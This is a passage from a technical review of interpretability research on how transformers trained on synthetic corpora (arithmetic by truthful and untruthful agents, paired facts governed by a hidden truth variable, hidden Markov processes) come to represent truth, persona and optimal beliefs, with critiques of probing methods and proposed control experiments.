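Grouping could work in two ways. The model might first identify the persona and then compute only the answer that fits it, or it might compute both answers and then select one. Joshi and colleagues investigated this in what they call preliminary experiments on the model trained on the corpus with seven agents and a truthful persona. They fitted one linear probe to read the true answer from the last layer and another to read the false answer. To simplify the task, each probe had to predict only the first digit at which the two answers differ. A control probe had to predict the answer that a different operator would have given.

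The table gives the accuracy of the probes on equations with the fourth operator.

| Probe's target | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 92.7% | 91.9% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Control for the true answer | 47.8% | 45.4% | 45.3% | 46.3% |
| False answer | 96.4% | 94.7% | 90.8% | 79.3% |
| Control for the false answer | 24.6% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 23.9% |

Even when the untruthful agent D is writing, the probes can read the true answer with 92.7% accuracy. The controls matter because a guess among ten digits can be right more than 10% of the time. For example, if x is a random whole number from 1 to 200, x + x begins with 1, 2 or 3 in 83% of cases. Accuracy is 45 to 72 percentage points higher for the real answers than for the controls, so the probes are reading something the model has computed about this operator.

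Joshi and colleagues infer that the model stores all possible answers and picks one according to the persona. The figures are better evidence that the model stores the answers than that it picks between them. Showing that it picks between them would have required changing the stored answer or the persona during a run and observing a change in the output. The figures also depend somewhat on which agent is writing. The probe for the false answer is wrong in 3.6% of D's equations but in 20.7% of G's, so the model seems to represent an answer less clearly when the agent is unlikely to give that answer.

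If the pattern also holds in larger models, it would help explain why fine-tuning on only a few examples can make a model more truthful. The fine-tuning would only have to change which answer the model selects, not teach it the answer.

### What the probe could have been reading

At the equals sign, the statement is incomplete and has no truth value yet. If A is truthful about an operator with probability 0.85, the best possible prediction at that point is that the next answer in the corpus has a 0.85 probability of being true. Joshi and colleagues' probe can therefore detect, at best, whether a true answer is expected.

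The probe's labels make the overlap with persona worse because they are based on whether the model's own answer is true, not the corpus's. A well-trained model that gives its most probable answer will always give the true answer for A, even though 15% of A's equations in the corpus are false. Truthful answers then coincide with the truthful persona on every example, so the two are completely aliased.

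An even simpler explanation than the persona is that the probe distinguishes agents by name. Every line starts with the agent's name, and a linear probe with 128 dimensions can usually divide four names into any two groups. It could therefore learn "A or B" even if the model had never grouped A with B. Such a probe would pass the test on new operators in the corpus with a persona and fail it in the other corpus. Joshi and colleagues found this pattern, but they held out only operators, not agents. Fitting the probe on A and C and testing it on B and D would distinguish the two explanations, because a probe that had learned only names would have no basis for grouping B with A.

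Separating persona from truth value requires probing a later position. Suppose agent A, who is truthful, is given the equation whose true answer is 63 and whose false answer is 96. If the first digit of the answer is 9, the agent is still truthful but the equation will be false, and the model has to represent that in some form to predict that a 6 comes next. A researcher could fit a probe at that digit and score it separately on the four combinations of persona and truth value, using equations that already exist. If truthful and untruthful agents give true answers with average probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, about 4,800 of the 96,000 test equations in the smallest corpus should be false ones by truthful agents, and as many should be true ones by untruthful agents. The line ends once the answer is complete, so the truth value is no longer useful for prediction and the model may not retain it.

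An intervention would show whether the model uses the direction. The researcher would measure the score along the direction at the equals sign in one of A's equations, then set the score to that value in the same equation by C. If the direction selects the operator's meaning, the probability of 63 should rise from about 0.1 to about 0.9, with a similar change for operators that weren't used to fit the direction. Joshi and colleagues report no such intervention and no probe test that varies agent and truth value independently. Their probing result is equally consistent with a persona direction and a direction for the names.

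The data used for larger models has the same overlap. Von Klinski and colleagues point out that current training sets for truth probes never separate what the default assistant believes from what a role-played character believes. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested the two separately. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin and used a truth probe to score claims that are false today, including some the figure would have believed ("The luminiferous aether transmits light waves") and some the figure would have rejected. The average false statement scores 0 on their scale and the average true one scores 1. Fine-tuning the model to play the figures raised the scores of claims they would have believed by only 0.05. Persona had some effect, since those claims still scored higher than false claims on the same topics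 that the figure would have rejected. But it changed the probe's scores far less than it changed the model's answers, which suggests that a truth probe in a large model need not be a persona probe.

### Limits of the arithmetic world

Joshi and colleagues name three differences between their corpus and real text. One is that true and false answers in the corpus are equally easy to compute, whereas in reality the truth may be simpler. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, gives an idea of how much this matters. Krestnikov trained models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then added up the probabilities a model gave to the correct solution and to every wrong solution the generative process could have produced, and measured the correct solution's share of that total.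 The share would be 50% for a model that only copied the frequencies in its training data.

In a model with 86 million parameters, the share was 48.8% when one consistent false rule produced the errors and 59.0% when the errors were random. The contrast has exceptions, since smaller models showed no preference for correct solutions in this corpus, and one other corpus with a single false rule gave a share above 50%. The arithmetic of Joshi and colleagues has one consistent false rule per operator, the setting that gives the truth the least advantage of its own. A larger model trained on scattered errors might favour true answers without grouping any agents.

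The truthful agents also agree on nearly everything, while careful sources in real text disagree about many facts and would form a looser group that is harder to detect. Joshi and colleagues concede that they have shown only that some feature groups truthful agents, and that feature could be spurious. Their definition of a persona is broad enough to include a model that relies on forum comments in which users say whether a post is true. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because almost any clue a model uses to separate true from false text could count as the mark of a persona.

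For probing, the most important difference between the arithmetic corpus and real text is that the corpus names the agent. Joshi and colleagues note that a model trained on real text has to infer who is writing, which may be harder. Names may also stop a model from learning to make this inference. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, generated text from 32 artificial grammars and trained some models with tokens identifying the grammar at the start of half the sequences. They tested all the models without these tokens. Given the first five symbols of a sequence, models trained without the tokens completed it grammatically 81% of the time, while models trained with the full set of tokens never did. Given 25 symbols, the rates were 82% and 83%. A model that always sees the agent's name, as in the arithmetic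 corpus, gets no practice inferring who made a statement from the statement itself. Ravfogel and colleagues, who present their hidden variable as a simple way to quantify the persona hypothesis, leave the name out, so their model can infer whether a text is truthful only from the facts in it.

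## Pairs of facts governed by one hidden truth variable

Ravfogel and colleagues built their corpus of paired facts to find out whether the facts alone can produce a truth direction, and how a transformer would compute it.

### The generative process

Ravfogel and colleagues hypothesize that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. The corpus implements this truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which they also tested on news articles.

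Each sequence has four tokens, x y x′ y′. The tokens x and x′ are subjects, such as countries, and y and y′ are attributes, such as capitals. Every subject x has exactly one correct attribute, g(x). The process picks two subjects at random and then draws a hidden variable T once for the whole sequence:

- With probability ρ, T is 1 and both attributes are correct, so y = g(x) and y′ = g(x′).
- With probability 1 − ρ, T is 0, and the process draws each attribute independently from all K attributes, with equal chances.

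"France Paris Italy Rome" is a typical sequence with T = 1, and "France Oslo Italy Cairo" is a typical one with T = 0. "France Paris Italy Cairo" can occur only if T is 0 and the random draw for France happens to be Paris.

### The gain from inferring the hidden variable

A language model's training loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits. Suppose that a model has memorised every correct attribute but ignores the first fact. Its best prediction for y′ gives the correct attribute a probability of a = ρ + (1 − ρ)/K and each wrong one b = (1 − ρ)/K. Its average loss is

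L(ignoring T) = −a log₂ a − (K − 1) b log₂ b

A model that knows T has no loss when T is 1, because the answer is certain. When T is 0, all K attributes are equally likely and the loss is log₂ K. On average,

L(knowing T) = (1 − ρ) log₂ K

As K grows, a approaches ρ and (K − 1)b approaches 1 − ρ. Since −log₂ b equals log₂ K − log₂(1 − ρ), the first loss approaches −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂ K. Subtracting the second loss leaves

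H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is the binary entropy of ρ, the uncertainty about a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with probability ρ.

| ρ | Saving per sequence, in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 |

The model never observes T, but checking the first fact reduces its loss almost as much as knowing T would. With ρ = 0.99 and K = 512, the values in the main experiments, knowing T would reduce the loss by 0.0805 bits per sequence, and checking the first fact reduces it by 0.0801. Most of this reduction comes from the rare false sequences, where a model that ignores the first fact has a loss of about 15.6 bits instead of 9. On a true sequence, its loss is only 0.014 bits higher than necessary.

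### Cancellation and normalisation

To see how a transformer could check the first fact, Ravfogel and colleagues analysed a model with a single attention layer in which training changes only the value matrix W. Each token has one input coordinate and one output coordinate, and only the output coordinates affect the prediction. Each position also has a marker. With 20 subjects and 20 attributes, there are 83 coordinates in total. At every position, attention applies W to each token so far and takes a plain average of the results.

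After training, W had a clear structure. If e stands for an input coordinate, u for an output coordinate and s(y) for the subject to which attribute y belongs, then

W e(x) = β₁ u(g(x)) − α₁ e(x)

W e(y) = α₂ e(s(y)) − β₂ u(y)

with all four coefficients positive. "France" therefore adds the expected attribute, Paris, on the output side and subtracts France on the input side. The observed attribute does the opposite: it subtracts itself on the output side and adds its own subject on the input side. If all four coefficients are 2, the two tokens together contribute:

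| Coordinate | After "France Paris" | After "France Rome" |
|---|---|---|
| France, input side | −2 + 2 = 0 | −2 |
| Italy, input side | 0 | 2 |
| Paris, output side | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 |
| Rome, output side | 0 | −2 |
| Squared length | 0 | 16 |

A match cancels and a mismatch does not. For any coefficients, the squared length after a match is smaller by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂.

Layer normalisation then turns this difference in length into a difference in direction. At the position of y, the residual stream also contains the token itself and the position marker, each with size 1, and attention halves the contributions in the table. The squared length is therefore 2 after a match and 2 + 16/4 = 6 after a mismatch. Dividing by the length shrinks the position marker from 1 to 0.71 after a match and to 0.41 after a mismatch, so a threshold of 0.56 separates true from false. The trained models use RMSNorm,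 a common variant of layer normalisation. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that RMSNorm's output always lies on a fixed ellipsoid. Information about the original length can therefore survive only in the vector's direction.

The same cancellation affects the prediction of y′. At the position of x′, attention averages three tokens, and "Italy" adds to the score for Rome. After "France Paris Italy", Paris has been cancelled, so Rome has the highest score. After "France Oslo Italy", Paris has not been cancelled, so it ties with Rome, and normalisation shrinks both scores more because the vector is longer. With coefficients of 2, and ignoring the terms that W produces from the position markers, Rome's share of the probability among the 20 attributes is 0.87 after the true fact and 0.38 after the false one. Most of that drop comes from the tie with Paris, since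 the share would still fall to 0.47 without the extra shrinking. A perfect predictor would give Rome only 0.05 after a false first fact, so this mechanism lowers the model's confidence, but not nearly enough.

### The two theorems

The first main theorem concerns this sharpening. Suppose that W has the structure above and that L is the length of the vector at x′ before normalisation. Then the score of the correct attribute g(x′) exceeds the highest competing score by

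min(β₁, β₂) / (3L) if y = g(x), and by 0 if y ≠ g(x)

Ravfogel and colleagues state the first value as a lower bound, with an explicit formula in place of L. The 3 comes from averaging over three positions, and the zero from the tie between g(x) and g(x′).

The second theorem concerns the truth direction at the position of y and has two parts. Without normalisation, no linear probe can separate true pairs from false ones. The reason is that the vector is then a sum of one part that depends on the subject and one that depends on the attribute, so any linear score must satisfy

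score(France, Paris) + score(Italy, Rome) = score(France, Rome) + score(Italy, Paris)

If both true pairs scored above a threshold and both false pairs below it, the two sides could not be equal.

With normalisation, a linear separation exists whenever α₁α₂ + β₁β₂ ≠ 0. If α₁ = α₂ = α and β₁ = β₂ = β, and the position markers' contributions also cancel, every example lies at least

δ = (1 / 2√2) · (1 − 1 / √(1 + (α² + β²)/4))

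from the boundary. The published formula has α² + β² where this one has (α² + β²)/4, because the proof drops the factor of ½ with which attention averages the two positions. The correction makes the guaranteed distance smaller but leaves the separation intact. With both coefficients at 2, δ is 0.15 rather than 0.24.

In the proof, the separating direction is the position marker, which has the same size for every sequence until normalisation divides it by the length. The direction therefore has no special connection to truth, and any other component of constant size would work equally well.

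A third theorem addresses why training would produce such a matrix. In a version without position markers, two large gradient steps on the prediction of y, followed by one on the prediction of y′, give W the required structure, apart from errors that shrink as the number of subjects grows. The first step stores the correct attributes. The second starts to subtract the subject, because after normalisation one coordinate can grow only if the others shrink. By the third step, what "France" added interferes with predicting Italy's capital. In true sequences "Paris" always follows "France", so training can adjust the attribute columns of W to remove that contribution. False sequences have almost no effect, because their random pairings average out.

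The trained matrix developed in a similar order. With 20 subjects and ρ = 0.8, the block that stores correct attributes appeared first, and the block that links attributes back to their subjects appeared last.

### Two phases of training

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained every part of a one-layer model, including its attention and token vectors. The main version used 512 subjects, 512 attributes, a width of 256 and ρ = 0.99, and trained on 50,000 batches of 128 sequences. They fitted logistic regression probes during training, on sets with equal numbers of true and false sequences, and averaged the results over five runs.

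Memorisation took fewer than 1,000 batches. The model then gave the correct second attribute a probability close to 1, whether the first fact was true or false. A truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million sequences, of which about 10,000 were false. Around the same time, the probability of the correct attribute in false sequences began to fall.

The entropy calculation may explain why the phases come in this order. Memorisation reduces the loss on y′ from 9 bits to about 0.17, and inferring T reduces it by only another 0.08 bits, about a hundredth as much. Consistent with this, the direction emerged later when ρ was higher, although it still emerged at ρ = 0.999. Ravfogel and colleagues have no theory that predicts the exact timing.

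Several details fit the proposed mechanism. Attention at x′ approximately averaged the first subject and attribute. A subject and its correct attribute had roughly opposite positions along the main axis of the token vectors, so a matching pair would largely cancel. The probes did no better than guessing before normalisation but worked after it. The trained matrix matched the idealised one less closely. It had much the same structure when the token vectors were random and frozen, but when they were trained too, part of the pattern disappeared and the runs varied more.

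The idealised model also predicts a truth direction at y, as soon as the first statement is complete. The fully trained model hardly had one there. With 512 subjects, the final AUROC in Ravfogel and colleagues' experiments was:

| Width of the model | At the first attribute, y | At the second subject, x′ |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 64 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| 128 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| 256 | 0.57 | 0.91 |

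The model needs the information only at x′, where it predicts the second attribute, and a single layer can compute it there directly. In four of five runs with three-layer models, however, the first layer computed the truth of the first fact at y, and the second layer copied the result to x′.

### The conflict when every statement is true

The theory does not match the fully trained model when ρ is 1. The training sequences then contain no false statements, and H₂(1) = 0, so inferring T does not reduce the loss. The third theorem still predicts cancellation, because it relies only on true sequences. Ravfogel and colleagues found a truth direction at ρ = 1 in the idealised model. That model was also less confident after false statements, even though its training data contained none. They found neither effect in the fully trained model.

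Attention explains the difference. The idealised model always averages over all the tokens, so it can remove the first pair's interference only by cancelling it. A model with trainable attention can ignore the first pair instead, and at ρ = 1 it quickly learned to attend only to the current token. This does not increase the training loss, but it removes the evidence needed to recognise a false sequence.

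Ravfogel and colleagues support this explanation by calculating the first gradient step on attention, which moves weight from x to x′. The calculation assumes that the model still divides its prediction equally between g(x) and g(x′). That assumption fits a model that has stored the facts but has not yet learned to cancel them. Once cancellation works, the model no longer splits its prediction this way, and the gradient moving attention to x′ is much weaker. Attention apparently shifts before the model learns cancellation.

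They concede that it does not explain why a direction still emerges with trainable attention when ρ is below 1. The entropy incentive is a plausible reason. Even at ρ = 0.999, ignoring the first pair raises the loss by about 0.01 bits per sequence, which may eventually be enough to make the model attend to it again. If so, the truth direction exists in the fully trained model because it improves predictions, while in the idealised model it is a by-product of removing a distraction.

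### What the direction could encode

The experiment explains how a direction that separates true from false sequences can arise without names, style or any other outside clue. It does not determine which variable the direction encodes, because at least four candidate variables almost always agree in this corpus.

The first two are the truth value of the first statement and the reliability of the whole sequence, T. They disagree only when T is 0 and the random draw picks the correct attribute. At ρ = 0.99 with 512 attributes, that happens once in 51,200 sequences, or about 125 times in the 6.4 million sequences of the full training run. The optimal belief in T is no easier to separate from truth value, since it is 0.99998 after a true first statement and 0 after a false one.

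The third candidate is frequency, which always agrees with truth value. Each subject appears with its correct attribute in 99.002% of its statements and with each wrong one in 0.002%. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this and say that "truth" in their setting means the frequent attribute.

The mechanism suggests surprise as a fourth candidate. On the output side, "France" adds the model's prediction of the next token, and the attribute that follows either cancels that prediction or fails to. The vector's length therefore measures whether the model predicted the attribute. Marks and Tegmark could distinguish truth from plausibility by adding "not" to their sentences, but this corpus has no negation or any other way to make an expected statement false.

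The direction's position is weak evidence that it represents reliability rather than the truth of the first statement. The model could record whether that statement is true at y, where the statement ends, but the probes succeed mainly at x′, where the model has to set how much it relies on its memory. However, a one-layer model might compute the truth value only at x′, where it becomes useful.

### Interventions on the toy models

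Ravfogel and colleagues report intervening on the direction only in Llama 3, a pretrained model, and not in any model trained on the four-token corpus. The direction appears at about the same time as the drop in confidence, which is consistent with the model using it, but one change in attention could also have caused both.

Adding the truth direction to the normalised vector at x′ would be uninformative in a one-layer model. Only the output matrix comes after that point, so adding a fixed vector changes each attribute's score by a fixed amount, whatever the second subject is. This might favour Rome over Cairo in every sequence, but it could not lower the model's confidence in whichever attribute is correct. In the idealised model, the output matrix ignores the position marker, so adding more of the marker would have no effect. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the model does not use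 the first fact, when it does so through the uncancelled rival and the length of the vector.

A better test would change the first pair's contribution before normalisation. The researcher could replace the contribution of "France Oslo" in one run with that of "France Paris" from another, leaving "Italy" unchanged. Rescaling the whole vector would not work, because normalisation would undo it. For the main corpus, a perfect predictor's probability of Rome should rise from about 0.002 to 0.99998. The researcher could also test the direction itself in the three-layer models that copy the result from y to x′, by switching the score at y after the first layer and checking whether the prediction at x′ changes.

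### Corpora that would separate the candidates

A useful control would draw a separate hidden variable for each of the two facts. Each fact would still be true with probability ρ, and every attribute would keep its frequency, but the truth of the first fact would no longer be evidence about the truth of the second. If co-occurrence causes the truth direction, a fully trained model should have no such direction at x′. The experiment at ρ = 1 comes closest to this control, but it removes all false statements as well as the benefit of encoding truth. In the idealised model with fixed attention, cancellation should still occur, because most pairs would still match.

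Separating truth value from frequency requires false statements that are common. Suppose that ρ is 0.5 and that each subject has one fixed misconception in place of the random errors. In the paired sequences, each subject appears 50 times with its correct attribute and 50 times with its misconception. The researcher then adds 200 unpaired statements per subject, all correct for half of the subjects and all false for the other half. The first half now have 250 correct statements and 50 false ones per subject, and the second half have the reverse, but in every paired sequence a correct first fact still means that the second will be correct. A perfect frequency probe would have an AUROC of 1 on the first half of the subjects and 0 on the second, while a perfect truth probe would have an AUROC of 1 on both.

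Such exact counts are a major advantage of invented facts. According to *The Future of Facts* (2026), the frequency of any particular fact in a modern training corpus is hard to estimate even with full access to the data, so its experiments use made-up entities, such as a disease whose cure is "Hoibalbali". The test should also cover several stages of training, because the checkpoints in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) alternated between following what is true and following what only sounds true.

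Even this corpus could not show that a direction encodes truth in a deeper sense, because "correct" would still mean only "found together with the other correct attributes". Mathematical problems, however, have an answer that is correct regardless of who states it or how often. Krestnikov trained models on such problems and varied the share of wrong solutions. When the errors followed one consistent rule, the models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs if 60% of the training solutions were wrong, and in 90% of pairs if 80% were wrong. Their outputs thus followed frequency, but Krestnikov fitted no probes, so we don't know whether the activations still separated correct from false solutions.

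The last pair to separate is truth value and reliability, which takes longer sequences and sources that are neither perfect nor hopeless. Suppose that each sequence contains three facts and that half of the sequences are reliable. In a reliable sequence, the process replaces each attribute with a random one 10% of the time, and in an unreliable sequence it always does so. With 512 attributes, the optimal beliefs are:

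| Facts so far | Optimal belief that the sequence is reliable | Chance that the next fact is correct |
|---|---|---|
| False | 0.091 | 0.084 |
| True, false | 0.979 | 0.881 |

The latest statement is false in both rows and its attribute is equally rare, so only a direction for reliability should give the second row a high score, as in the corpus of Nora and Otto. The belief is so high in the second row because an unreliable sequence almost never gives the correct attribute by chance. One true statement therefore raises the belief more than one false statement lowers it.

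It is unclear how much a model would rely on a source's reliability if it competed with repetition. *Believe It or Not* (2025) used fine-tuning to implant false facts in language models and found that consistent, direct repetition mattered more than how credible the documents' sources appeared. However, that credibility came from technical language and the names of people and institutions, whereas a source in the three-fact corpus could gain credibility only by being right.

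## Processes for which the correct belief can be computed exactly

In the corpus of Nora and Otto, the optimal belief about the author is a single number that takes only a few values in short texts. Other researchers have trained transformers on processes whose optimal beliefs consist of several numbers and take thousands of values. They can then compare a probe's output with the exact belief for every possible text, which is a harder test than sorting statements into true and false.

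### Hidden Markov models and optimal beliefs

Most of these processes are hidden Markov models. Such a process is in one of a fixed set of hidden states. At each step it outputs a token and either stays in the same state or moves to another, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. A reader sees the tokens but not the states. A text written by either Nora or Otto, whose author is not named, is a simple case with two hidden states, one per author, and no movement between them.

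*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a process called Mess3. It has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C, each typical of a different state. In the paper's version, the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then outputs the token typical of the resulting state with probability 0.85, and each of the other tokens with probability 0.075.

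A reader who knows these numbers can update a belief about the hidden state after every token x:

b′(j) = e(x | j) · Σᵢ b(i) T(i, j) / P(x)

Here b(i) is the old belief in state i, T(i, j) is the chance of moving from state i to state j, and e(x | j) is the chance that state j outputs x. P(x) is the sum of the numerators over all j, so the new beliefs add up to 1.

Before the first token, each state has a probability of 1/3. After an A, the belief in A's state is 0.85 and the belief in each of the others is 0.075. At the next step, before the token is seen, the chance of being in A's state is 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.773, and the chance for each other state is 0.114. If the token is B, multiplying each chance by that state's probability of producing a B gives 0.058 for A's state, 0.097 for B's state and 0.009 for the third. Dividing these by their sum gives the beliefs in the fourth row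 of the table.

| Tokens so far | A's state | B's state | C's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| B, A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

The last two rows differ because the process may have changed state since the first token, so recent tokens count for more. The three beliefs always add up to 1, so each row is a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. The points for all possible texts form a pattern that contains smaller and smaller copies of itself. This arrangement of points is called the belief geometry of the process.

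### Matching the whole geometry

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer of width 64 to predict the next token of Mess3. They recorded its residual stream for every input that fits in its ten-token window and used linear regression to predict the three optimal beliefs from the activations. The projected activations reproduced the triangle, including much of its fine structure.

This regression had to put each point at its correct position in the triangle, which is a stricter test than a probe for a yes-or-no label, where each point only has to fall on the correct side of a boundary. A linear map from 64 dimensions onto a triangle has only 130 adjustable parameters, while a window of ten tokens allows 88,572 different sequences of one to ten tokens.

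A flexible enough projection of high-dimensional data can produce a desired shape by chance, so Shai and colleagues ran several controls to test for this. They repeated the regression at different stages of training and found that the pattern emerged gradually, so the architecture alone did not produce it. They also fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%, with nearly the same error. Finally, they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which preserved the overall shape but broke the link between each text and its belief. The regression then placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

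The shuffled control rules out an accident of projection, but the activations could still contain something simpler than the optimal belief, such as a weighted record of recent tokens. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found such a record inside a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3. Its attention layer added up a separate correction for each earlier token, based on the evidence that token alone gives about the current state. In the version of Mess3 they studied, where tokens are less informative and the state changes more often, the corrections were multiplied by 0.55 for each step back. The resulting geometry was also a fractal, but visibly different from that of the optimal beliefs. The activations matched the optimal beliefs only after the next component, the multilayer perceptron.

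After a long run of A tokens in that version, adding the separate corrections gives A's state a probability of 0.93, whereas Bayes's rule gives 0.82. A probe that only identified the most probable state would give the same answer in both cases. Comparing the full geometry shows the difference, and so also shows the stage at which the model has finished combining the evidence.

### Beliefs and predictions of the next token

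In Mess3, the probability that the next token is A equals 0.114 + 0.659 × (the belief in A's state), and the same holds for B and C. The beliefs and the next-token probabilities are therefore linear functions of each other, so no linear probe can distinguish them, as Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. Even if a probe's output matches the correct beliefs perfectly, the model might represent beliefs about the hidden state or only the next-token probabilities it is about to output.

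Testing whether a model represents beliefs or only next-token predictions requires a process in which different beliefs lead to the same prediction. Shai and colleagues used one that outputs two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is random whatever the first was, but a reader must remember the first to predict the third. The process has five hidden states and 36 distinct optimal beliefs, many of which imply the same next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues found that distances between the optimal beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between points in the model's representation (R² = 0.95), while distances between next-token probabilities explained 31%.

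However, the match appeared only when the regression used the activations of all layers together, and no single layer contained the whole geometry. This is plausible, since a distinction that doesn't affect the next token can disappear before the output. But combining layers also makes the test easier, because the regression could use at least 256 numbers per position to place only 36 distinct beliefs. A useful additional control would shuffle the targets among the 36 beliefs, so that all texts with the same belief still share a target, but that target belongs to a different belief.

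Balcells and colleagues gave six pretrained models prompts of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models and made the same comparison. In two of their four families of processes, the activations predicted the optimal beliefs better than the true next-token probabilities did. This advantage closely followed the calculated amount of information that the next-token probabilities leave out. There was no advantage for Mess3, where that amount is zero.

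They also found reasons to distrust a high R² on its own. They replaced the letters with sequences in which each letter depended on at most the previous one. In three of the four families, regressions still recovered much of the belief that the last 20 letters would have implied under the original process. Much of the R² can therefore come from a record of recent letters. Better evidence is how much more accurate the regressions are on sequences from the real process, and for some processes they were no more accurate.

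A researcher looking for truth directions faces the same problem. If a statement's truth affects the prediction of the next token, a probe for truth may be detecting that prediction instead. The test should therefore include positions where truth makes no difference to the next token but will matter later. Failing to find a direction there would not be conclusive, because a model can predict perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-written weights that does this for the three-bit process.

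### Five hidden factors in one stream

A corpus about truth needs several planted variables at once, and *Transformers learn factored representations* by Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tests how a model represents them. They ran five small processes in parallel. Three were versions of Mess3, with three possible outputs each, and two were of a more general type, with four possible outputs each. Beliefs about each process vary in two dimensions. At every step they merged the five outputs into one token, for 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 possible tokens.

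Token 347, for example, stands for the outputs 2, 1, 2, 0 and 3. Token 348 stands for 0, 2, 2, 0 and 3. The model receives only an arbitrary identifier for each token, so it must learn from the sequences that there are five processes and which tokens share an output.

There are two natural ways to represent beliefs about five processes with three states each. A joint representation assigns a probability to every combination of their states. These probabilities add up to 1, so this takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. A factored representation keeps a separate belief for each process. Each belief has three probabilities that add up to 1, so it takes two dimensions, and all five take 10.

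Two yes-or-no variables have four possible combinations. The probabilities of these combinations sum to one, so any three determine the fourth. If the variables are independent, two numbers are enough, because the probability of each combination is the product of the variables' separate probabilities. If the variables are correlated, a third number is needed to record the correlation.

Shai and colleagues measured how many dimensions the model used by counting the directions needed to account for 95% of the variation in its activations. The count fell from about 100 at the start of training to about 11. By the same measure, a factored representation would need 10 directions and a joint one 135. The main model had a width of only 120, so it could not have held the joint representation, but models with a width of 480 also tended to use the factored one.

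They then let one process vary while keeping the outputs of the other four fixed, which showed the directions the model used for each process. These directions overlapped heavily before training. After training, the two main directions for each process were nearly at right angles to those for the others. The separation was approximate, since the processes needed 14 dimensions in total when counted separately and 12 when counted together. The separation was already present in the vectors that the model assigns to tokens, before the first layer.

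Each of the five beliefs determines the probabilities of its own process's next output, and those probabilities determine the belief. The experiment therefore shows that the model separates five parts of its prediction but, as with Mess3 on its own, cannot show whether those parts are beliefs about hidden states or predictions of outputs.

### Dependent factors and a lossy shortcut

Separate beliefs can be sufficient even when the variables are not independent. In a second experiment, Shai and colleagues arranged the five processes in a chain, so that the output of one process determined which version of the next one ran. The model again settled at 10 dimensions. Separate beliefs are sufficient here because the token reveals all five outputs. Once the reader knows which version of a process ran, it can use that process's output to update the belief about it without using the other beliefs.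 The general condition is that the beliefs start uncorrelated and each token lets the reader update them separately.

Shai and colleagues broke this condition by replacing some tokens with random ones. If a token would be a surprising output for the first process, it is more likely to be a random replacement, so the reader should give it less weight as evidence about the other four. The beliefs become correlated, and a representation that keeps them separate loses information.

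The models nevertheless began with separate beliefs. Even when half of the tokens were random, the activations shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With heavy noise, the activations later expanded into more dimensions and the predictions improved, but with little noise the models kept the separate beliefs to the end of training.

Shai and colleagues take this as evidence that transformers have a built-in preference for separating variables. A simpler possible explanation is that separate beliefs provide most of the available improvement in prediction, so training would find them first, just as models of paired facts memorise before they infer whether a sequence is truthful. The two explanations imply different results for a process in which separate beliefs hardly improve prediction, and agent and truth value can form such a process.

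### Agent and truth value

Suppose that Nora or Otto, with equal probability, writes a short document about a lamp that is equally likely to be on or off. The text doesn't name the author, and nothing the model has learned reveals the state of this particular lamp. As before, Nora states the truth 90% of the time and Otto 10% of the time. The document begins "The lamp is on." The optimal beliefs are now:

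| | Lamp on, statement true | Lamp off, statement false |
|---|---|---|
| Nora | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Otto | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The probability that Nora is writing is still 0.5, and so is the probability that the statement is true. The statement therefore leaves the separate beliefs about agent and truth value unchanged, but in the joint belief the two are now almost perfectly correlated.

Keeping only the separate beliefs causes an error when the next piece of evidence arrives. Suppose the document then describes a photograph that shows the lamp on, and such photographs show the lamp's real state 80% of the time. The four probabilities become 0.72 and 0.02 for Nora and 0.08 and 0.18 for Otto. The statement is therefore true with probability 0.80, and Nora is the author with probability 0.74. A model that had kept only the separate beliefs would also give the statement 0.80, but it would leave Nora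 at 0.5, because the photograph is evidence about the author only through the statement, and the model would have lost the link between the two.

The optimal representation of agent and truth value in this corpus has three dimensions, so two directions at right angles cannot represent all of it. Overlap between a truth direction and a speaker direction is not by itself a reason to dismiss either one. Researchers could test for the joint belief by fitting a regression to all four probabilities and checking whether it recovers both the correlation and the two separate beliefs.

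If the text says that Nora is writing, the problem disappears, because the agent is certain and one number for the lamp is enough. Separate representations of agent and truth value would also lose nothing for memorised facts such as "The Danube flows into the Black Sea", which have a definite truth value for a model that knows them. But in the original corpus of Nora and Otto, the truth of a past statement matters for prediction only as evidence about the author. An optimal predictor needs one number at that point, and the theory gives no reason to expect a second direction for truth.

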